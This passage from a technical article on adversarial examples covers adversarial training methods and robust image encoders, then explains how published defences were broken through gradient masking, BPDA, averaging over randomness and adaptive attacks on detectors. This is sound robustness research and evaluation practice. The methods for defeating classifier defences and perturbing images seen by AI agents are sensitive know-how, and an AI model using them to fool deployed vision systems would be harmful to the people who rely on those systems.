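JPEG compression conflicts more directly with imperceptibility, because it mainly discards the fine detail where attacks such as SSAH place their changes. The 2018 attack by Luo and colleagues is designed to survive such processing by continuing to widen the gap between the target class and the others after the model has made the error. With the same limit on texture-weighted distance, 76% of its successful examples still worked after JPEG compression, compared with 52.3% for the fast gradient sign method. The saliency map attack, whose changes were the easiest to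 see, came second in these robustness tests. Its few large changes survive processing better than many small ones.

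## How are adversarial examples used as training data?

The 2013 paper that made adversarial examples famous also contained the first attempt to train on them. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and repeatedly replacing part of the pool with new ones. The network's error rate on the ordinary test set fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the adversarially trained network classified little more than ten more digits correctly than the one trained with dropout.

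The team compared the procedure to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision technique. Developers search the training set for images to which the model gives a low probability of the correct class, then train further with more weight on those images. Adversarial training instead constructs difficult images, and makes new ones as the model changes. Random crops and shifts, by contrast, come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of the model's weaknesses.

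In the 2013 work, accuracy improved only when the team perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images, and trained the layers above on those perturbed outputs. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow's group later improved accuracy on MNIST by altering only the images, which is how nearly all adversarial training now works.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote down the objective that became standard. With θ for the model's weights, it is:

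minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the model misclassify it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack described earlier, to approximate it:

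```
for each epoch (one pass through the training data)
    for each batch of images x with labels y
        δ ← PGD attack on the current model, within budget ε
        g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to the weights
        weights ← weights − learning rate × g
```

This loop might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the most damaging δ changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justify the loop with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth function, a step that lowers the loss at the worst δ also lowers the worst-case loss. The developer can therefore treat δ as fixed during that step. The theorem does not strictly apply to their networks, which contain functions with kinks, or to PGD, which finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments, however, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

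In the earlier example, a classifier with weights (2, −3, 1) gives a three-value image a score of 0.5, which an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower to −0.1, a wrong answer. One training update on the original image, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises the score to 0.594, but the attacker can still lower it to −0.017. If the update uses the attacked image instead, the original image's score rises to 0.616 and the attacker can lower it only to 0.008, so the attack fails. The second update works better partly because it increases the sum of the weights' absolute values less, from 6 to 6.08 instead of 6.11. The most the attacker can lower the score is that sum multiplied by the budget.

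Adversarial training also needs a larger network. A simple boundary that separates a set of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that avoids the boxes has to be more complicated. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples they gave the same answer for every image.

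For CIFAR-10, the team made a standard network's layers ten times as wide. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% in the robust version whose results appear earlier. Attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained copy lowered the robust version's accuracy only to 86.0%, but attacks from a separately trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%. Testing only with attacks from ordinarily trained copies would therefore have made the network look much more robust than it was.

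The main practical drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per update, and a ten-step attack adds ten more, so by a simple count each update takes eleven times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the arithmetic more closely and got a factor of nine. An ordinary update takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Each attack step takes only as much as two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Ten steps are therefore equivalent to 20 forward passes, and the rest of the update in their version of adversarial training is equivalent to seven, for a total of 27.

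### Sudden failure with one-step attacks

Replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method removes most of this extra computation, because each attack then uses only one gradient. This works well at small budgets, where the loss is nearly linear and one step finds almost the same change as many. At larger budgets, training can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with one-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 74.7% at a budget of 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, but 0.00% at both 12/255 and 16/255. Each network was tested at the budget used to train it. The network trained at 16/255 still classified 74.6% of clean images correctly.

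Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust. The attack relies on the gradient at its starting point, so the network can change the shape of its loss to make the step harmless, even though more damaging changes exist within the size limit. Training then continues on images that are effectively clean.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the failure in one CIFAR-10 run at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist the one-step attack. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from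 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack used in training no longer pointed towards the damaging changes.

A weak test would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing against ten-step PGD. The best early sign was a decline in the similarity between the two attack directions over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Developers who check the network once per epoch would not see that decline.

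Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Because the loss changes so little, training barely pushes the weights back toward the average. To fix this, Pan monitors robust accuracy on held-out images and resets the weights to their average when that accuracy drops too far.

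The resets work only with a modified loss that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With that loss, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none did with them. AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%, the best for a fast method on the benchmark Pan used. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 0.25 points higher than a multi-step method with about half the computation. The resets fail with plain one-step training because the average eventually collapses along with the weights. Pan's explanation is therefore incomplete for plain one-step training, the method on which Pan measured the collapse. The flat training loss explains why the weights do not return, but not why they keep moving away.

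### Gradual decline with multi-step attacks

Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows it in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, then fell significantly as training continued. During this decline, the loss on attacked training images kept falling and clean test accuracy stayed stable, so neither measure revealed the problem.

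The network is learning to resist attacks on its training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports results for one leading CIFAR-10 model, which correctly classified 99.2% of training images and 93.3% of test images when they were clean, a gap of about 6 points. Under a strong gradient attack, it scored 93.4% on the training images and 73.9% on the test images, a gap of almost 20 points.

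As a precaution, researchers often keep the version of the network that had the best robust accuracy on held-out images, rather than the last one. Softer labels can also help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hard labels, which assign 100% probability to one class, often lead to robust overfitting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes training on large numbers of generated images as the most effective remedy so far. This suggests that a shortage of training data causes much of the problem.

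### Separating accuracy from stability

The standard objective trains only on attacked images, so it combines two demands: the model should recognise the object, and its answer should not change under attack. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each demand its own term:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

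The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one, and is zero when they are identical. The constant β sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5.

In the three-value example, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 62.2% on the clean image and 47.5% on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.474 and the divergence is 0.044, so with β = 5 the total loss is 0.474 + 0.219 = 0.693. A classifier that gave every image the same probabilities would have a divergence of zero but a high clean loss. The divergence doesn't depend on the label, so training could also use it on unlabeled images.

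The formula is based on splitting robust error into two parts, the share of clean images the model gets wrong and the share it gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong. A model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy gets 6.4% of clean images wrong, and an attacker can change its answer on another 18.3%. Most of its errors under attack therefore come from images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

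Most of the leading training recipes use TRADES, but it does not always beat the standard objective. When Amini and colleagues trained the same small CIFAR-10 network both ways, the standard objective gave 84.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 83.0% and 47.0%. But they report a β of only 0.6 for TRADES, which puts much less weight on stability than usual.

### Larger models, generated images and more compute

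Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen mainly because researchers have trained larger networks on more images. The extra images come from diffusion models, the image generators described in the previous section, which were trained on CIFAR-10. These models generate images of a requested class, so each image already has a label. The table shows results at 8/255 under AutoAttack, from Huang and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues, and Amini and colleagues. WRN stands for WideResNet, a common type of network, and the two numbers give its depth and relative width.

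| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The second and third rows use the same network, but the third also uses six times as much training. Longer training probably explains little of the gain, since doubling it added only 0.6 points with 1 million images.

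The improvement does not fully extend to other kinds of attack. Huang and colleagues also tested these models, all trained for the L-infinity norm, under an L2 budget of 0.5. Moving from the third row to the fourth raised L-infinity accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered L2 accuracy from 70.25% to 69.78%.

Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 200 training runs to find out how far this approach could go. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million weights, and they varied both the number and the quality of the generated images. They measured quality by the Fréchet distance between generated and real images. For a perfect generator, they estimate the loss of a network with N weights, trained on D images, as:

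L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

This is a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training. L is the TRADES loss on test images. Doubling both N and D takes four times as much compute but reduces each of the first two terms by only about 15%. To convert the loss into robust accuracy, the team fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. For 300 million weights and 100 million perfect images, the two formulas give a robust accuracy of 74.4%, which rises to 76.7% when both numbers are doubled.

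The last term in the scaling law, 0.48, does not shrink however large the model and dataset become. It corresponds to a predicted plateau of 89.8% robust accuracy. With one of the best real generators the team used, the constant is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%. These predictions are for a 40-step PGD attack, which typically gives robust accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack.

The law also led to better models. According to the law, the previous record holder, the WRN-70-16 in the table, was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. For the record of 73.71%, often rounded to 74%, the team trained a larger network on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. A separate model trained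 only on generated images reached 71.7%.

The team estimates that scaling alone would require around 10^30 arithmetic operations to match human performance, which it puts at about 90% in the small study described earlier. That is hundreds of millions of times as many operations as its best model needed, and would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years.

The height of the plateau is less certain than the slow rate of improvement. Another version of the scaling law gives a final constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. Both versions extrapolate far beyond data from one family of networks and one training method, and a different architecture or method could follow a different curve.

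Huang and colleagues tried one such method in February 2026. During training, they also rewarded the classifier when its internal response to an attacked image resembled a diffusion model's internal response to the same picture. With a vision transformer and 50 million generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%. The gains are modest, but the method does not slow the finished classifier.

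### How robust the best models are

The last row of the table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which covers models published up to 2024. The later model by Huang and colleagues scores about 1.5 points higher on clean images but about three points lower under attack.

The record depends on a small step after training. MeanSparse takes Bartoldson's finished model and, in each channel (a set of related values inside the network), replaces values close to the channel's average with that average. The idea is that such small variations carry little information about the object but give an attacker something to exploit. This adds 1.57 points of robust accuracy and barely lowers clean accuracy.

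MeanSparse also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Small changes to a replaced value no longer affect the output, so an attack that follows gradients gets no signal from it. To check whether this explained the improvement, the team designed an attack that avoids the replaced values. On a small network, MeanSparse had raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 51.56% to 53.89%, and accuracy under the new attack was still 53.56%. The gain also persisted under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. But the team did not report results for the new attack on the record-holding model, so Bartoldson's 73.71% is better supported.

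The measured benefit of such additions can depend on the attack used to test them. Gonçalves and colleagues' module, which rescales a network's internal values, raised a small network's accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary version of the same network. Bunzel looked up the missing figures for nearly all of the 186 robust models in the comparison. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models score on average, and the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust model on each benchmark.

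| Benchmark and budget | Average shortfall | Shortfall, exact matches only | Most robust model, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.80% / 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.13% / 44.78% |

About half of the comparisons substitute a related network because nobody had published a score for an ordinary network of the same design. The third column excludes these comparisons, which changes the result most on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

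The averages include many older models, so they overstate the current shortfall on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives 95.34% as the ordinary accuracy for a WRN-70-16, using a smaller network as a stand-in. The robust WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images scores 93.25%, only about two points less. But the ordinary network was trained without those extra images, which might have improved it too. Measuring the loss of accuracy properly would require training the same network on the same images with and without attacks.

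The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, models trained with a more stable one-step method had a clean accuracy of 89.3% at a budget of 2/255, 86.3% at 4/255 and 52.9% at 16/255. Their robust accuracy, measured at the same budgets, was 73.1%, 59.8% and 22.5%.

### Is the accuracy cost unavoidable?

In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a theoretical model to argue that making a classifier robust inherently reduces its accuracy somewhat, even if it is trained well. If a faint pattern helps identify the class but an attacker can reverse it, as with the non-robust features discussed earlier, a robust classifier must ignore the pattern and lose the information it carries.

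In the earlier example of striped pictures, suppose the stripe's direction is unreadable in one picture in ten, while an imperceptible difference in brightness always identifies the class. An ordinary classifier can use the brightness and get every picture right. A robust classifier has to guess on the unreadable pictures, so it gets about 95% right. More data or a larger network cannot close that gap, because the attacker can change the only information that would help.

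This may not account for much of the shortfall on real photographs. People recognise most objects without relying on imperceptible patterns, so the visible information is often sufficient. Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together as researchers added data and enlarged their networks. In the table above, clean accuracy rises from 84.62% to 93.68% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 73.71%. Much of the shortfall in earlier models therefore came from limited data, small networks and imperfect training.

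Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes partly from how robustness is defined. The usual definition requires the model to give the same answer for every change within the budget, even when the change alters the right answer. Bartoldson found that about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images no longer matched their labels, which supports this objection.

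These positions are compatible. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable whenever the attacker can alter part of the useful information, and the amount depends on the data and the size of the perturbation allowed. Existing results do not show how much of the remaining shortfall on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is unavoidable, but the steady improvement suggests the unavoidable part is smaller than the averages in Bunzel's comparison.

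### Image encoders for vision-language models

Adversarial training of a whole vision-language model would be very expensive, so researchers often train only its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into an embedding. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP's encoder without using labels. With φ for the encoder under training and φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original, its objective is:

minimise the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

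The attack moves the picture's embedding as far as it can from its original position, and training then adjusts the encoder to move it back. Because the new encoder's embeddings stay close to the old ones, developers can put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. The training targets the weakness exploited by the transfer attacks described earlier, which move a picture's embedding towards that of a different picture.

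Later studies cited in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) extend the approach. *Sim-CLIP* (2026) also fine-tunes the image encoder without labels, but uses a siamese design, in which two copies of a network with shared weights process the clean and attacked versions of a picture. *Robustness in Both Domains* argues that CLIP's text encoder also needs to be robust, since an attacker may be able to change the words as well as the picture. Robust encoders may also help measure how visible a change is. A 2025 paper proposes using them for learned similarity measures like those in the previous section, because an attacker can otherwise exploit these measures.

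## How are they used to test a defence, and why have so many tests been wrong?

A developer who reports a robust accuracy of 60% claims that, for six images out of ten, no permitted change will fool the model. A successful attack on any of those six refutes the claim, but a failed attack proves little. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a critic needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure, so a good test is designed to lower it.

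Testers can lower the measured robust accuracy by counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, and so does their average. But only four images withstand both attacks, so the tester should report 40%.

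*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences did not work. Most research groups no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so each paper on the subject usually reports breaking eight or more.

### Gradient masking

Many of these defences had the same fault, gradient masking. They disrupted the gradients that attacks use to find adversarial examples, but such examples still existed within the allowed perturbation size.

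The three-value classifier from earlier sections, with weights (2, −3, 1), shows how this happens. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change the image (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), which the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a developer adds a defence that rounds every value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising the first value from 0.5 to 0.51 no longer changes the score, because 0.51 rounds back to 0.5. The same is true of the other two values, so the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD), started at the original image, therefore stays there and finds no adversarial example. But rounding doesn't change (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), so the classifier still gets that image wrong.

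*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trick on a full-sized network. Rounding the network's final scores very finely makes every gradient zero or undefined, but an attacker can remove the rounding. One published defence had a similar fault by accident, because it applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its scores. The two cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable.

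Athalye and colleagues found three causes of masking in published defences:

- Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding or image compression.
- Some act at random, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw.
- Some pass the image through a very long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks or grows at each one. If each of 100 steps shrinks it by a tenth, less than 0.003% of it is left.

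### Attacking through the defence

The same team developed a remedy for each cause. For a step with no useful gradient, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the model's output, but replaces the step with a smooth function that gives similar results when it computes the gradient. For rounding, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient of the score in the example is then (2, −3, 1) again, and one sign step of 0.1 makes the model give the wrong answer.

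The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack must also use the real defence to compute the output, and the smooth replacement only to compute the gradient. Using the replacement for both made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

For randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, which researchers call expectation over transformation (EOT):

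gradient ≈ (1/n) · [ ∇L(f₁(x + δ), y) + … + ∇L(fₙ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f₁ to fₙ are n random versions of the defended model. One defence randomly switched off parts of the network. Drawing ten versions per step was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

When a defence passes an image through a long chain of computation, the attack searches only among images the chain would leave unchanged, so it needs no gradient through the chain.

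### The record of broken defences

Around 2016, several groups turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know the detector existed. Carlini and Wagner then broke all ten with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

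One detector added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to an MNIST digit classifier. It caught 98.5% of examples made against the unprotected classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another design used a separate network as the detector. To fool both networks at once, the team combined them into a single classifier with an extra class, whose score was

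(detector's output + 1) × highest score of any ordinary class

The detector's output is positive when it flags an image. If the highest ordinary score is 8 and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If the output is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and loses. Any image that makes the combined classifier choose the attacker's target class therefore fools the original classifier and gets past the detector. This attack also succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31.

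Athalye and colleagues next examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table shows four of the seven, the first two tested on CIFAR-10 and the other two on ImageNet.

| Defence | Method | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
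|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one, according to an image generator | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds parts of it | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |

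Thermometer encoding effectively rounds its inputs. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Its developers designed an attack for these codes and used it for both training and testing. That attack was weak, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. Its true accuracy was 30% or less, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training. The other two of the nine defences used forms of adversarial training, and the team could not refute the claims made for them.

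Testing practice then improved. In 2017 almost no new defence came with an adaptive attack, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to see whether the results had become reliable, and broke all of them. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They also say some of the underlying ideas may still have merit.

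Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Often, the developers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without changing it to suit their own. In one case, the developers had attacked all four terms of a score, although only one had much influence. Attacking that term, and imitating the scores of clean images to get past a detector, cut accuracy to 1%. In another case, the developers trained the network with an unusual loss but tested it with attacks based on the usual one. Accuracy fell below 0.5% when the attack used the training loss.

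A detector called The Odds are Odd shows why the attack has to fit the defence. It compares a model's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the boundary, where a little noise changes the answer. PGD goes further past the boundary, but makes the model unusually confident. The detector recognises both patterns, and its developers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the altered image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

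### How one defence fell

Another of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs (the top tenth in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for a version that also used adversarial training.

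Tramèr and colleagues began by reading the paper and the code for gaps in the original tests. The developers had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Their black-box tests transferred examples from a separately trained copy of the network, a method they considered the strongest black-box attack. They had not tried any attack that queries the defended model directly.

The team then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find errors only by luck. To see why, they plotted the network's scores along a random direction from a clean image. The plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. A gradient computed on one stretch gives no information about the next jump.

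This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. In the rounding example, 0.51 always rounds to 0.5. But if the attacker first adds a random shift of up to 0.05 in either direction, it rounds to 0.6 one time in ten, so the average result is 0.51. The average therefore rises steadily with the input, which gives the attacker a slope to measure.

At each step, the team averaged over 20,000 random changes to the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%. The attack takes a lot of computation, about two million model evaluations per image. The defence had made the network less robust. In tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, an adversarially trained network of the same type without this defence still scored 44.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

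### Warning signs

An attacker with more knowledge, more steps or a larger budget should never do worse. If one does, the attack is probably failing for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
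- Random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

The rounding example shows the fourth sign. PGD from the original image finds no adversarial example, yet at least one in 64 random points within the budget fools the classifier. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% under examples transferred from another model.

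Simple arithmetic can also expose a bad result. One of the thirteen defences had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues cut the defence's accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031.

Researchers began to conclude that a defence with none of the five signs did not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake, because some defences, particularly those that add random noise inside the network, can pass all five checks and still appear robust because they mask gradients. Researchers can therefore use the signs to detect a faulty test, but not to confirm that a test was sound.

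### What a sound test includes

The papers by Athalye's and Tramèr's teams suggest the following checklist:

- State the threat model precisely, and publish the code and the trained model.
- Attack the whole defence, including any part that cleans or rejects images. If that proves too hard, find the parts that matter most and attack those.
- Check that a higher loss really means a more successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues found tests in which even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed errors.
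- Run the attack until more steps and restarts stop helping. A defence that makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust.
- Include attacks that query the model without using gradients. Transferred examples are not enough, because even the best usually succeed less than half the time.
- Compare the result with adversarial training alone, if the defence includes it.
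- Design a new adaptive attack after the last change to the defence. Athalye and colleagues compare this to keeping a test set separate until training is over.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore put together AutoAttack in 2020, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
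2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio.
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest harmful change.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with the set. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, reports that they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

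RobustBench, the public catalogue behind many of the scores in earlier sections, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To enter, a model must have usable gradients and must classify each image without randomness or an optimisation process. These rules keep out many defences that would score well only because they mask gradients. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, in case developers start designing defences around AutoAttack.

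The rules also show that AutoAttack is weakest against defences that use detectors, non-differentiable steps or long purification processes. It has no special method for these, so a good score for such a defence means less. It can also miss errors in ordinary models. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, an attack that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets imbalanced gradients, which occur when one of the two scores in the margin loss has a much larger gradient than the other, so an attack mostly follows the larger one. Margin Decomposition handles the two scores separately.

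A fixed set of attacks under one norm also cannot measure robustness to other changes. In a benchmark that Talluri describes, 16 models faced nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Diffusion purification and TRADES

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation as well. The process is random and has many steps, so it combines two of the causes of gradient masking. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure, a well-known version. That is close to the best results from adversarial training.

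Work published in 2025 found that such scores were far too high. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found two faults in earlier tests, which had computed the gradients through the diffusion process incorrectly and had purified each attacked image only once. With both faults corrected, the robustness collapsed. A separate study by Xiao and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

Purifying each image only once in a test can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the model misclassifies an attacked image in 30% of its random runs. With a single run, that image will probably pass as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of causing at least one error. A defender could take a majority vote over many runs, which would normally give the right answer in this case, but Kassis and colleagues broke that version too.

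Adversarial training can mask gradients. Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that TRADES does so at certain settings of batch size, learning rate and its stability weight β. According to Talluri, the study also proposes a way to detect the problem and reduces it by adding random noise to training images. The finding matters most for small studies that test TRADES models only with PGD. RobustBench's scores should be less affected, because it uses AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

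### How developers test new defences in 2026

New defences still differ widely in how hard their developers try to break them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests ways to clean the images that an AI agent sees on shopping pages, using perturbations large enough to notice. Against an attacker who did not know about the cleaning, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack, which used BPDA to get through the compression and averaged over the noise, cut these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%.

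Habibi and colleagues only partly adapted their attack to their defence. Their network contains units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a common state, and these units start from random positions. Without adversarial training, the network scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than the RobustBench record of 75.28%. They used a version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 random draws. They also tried PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack and examples transferred from another network. None of the attacks they list targets the oscillators themselves.

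Habibi and colleagues say the score is not directly comparable with the RobustBench record because the tests differ. The score is also weaker evidence than it looks, since DiffPure's 71.29% came from the same version of AutoAttack. Going from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators sharply reduced robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy. Habibi and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness depends on particular oscillator dynamics. It could also mean that the two-dimensional version is harder to attack with gradients. An attack designed for the oscillators would help to show which explanation is right.

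Gonçalves and colleagues knew how k-Winners Take All had failed, and designed their own module without its abrupt selection of the largest outputs. But their main comparison uses only standard attacks. The module raised accuracy far more under 20-step PGD than under AutoAttack, so it may make PGD less effective as well as the network somewhat more robust. An adaptive attack could reduce the 3-point gain that remains under AutoAttack.

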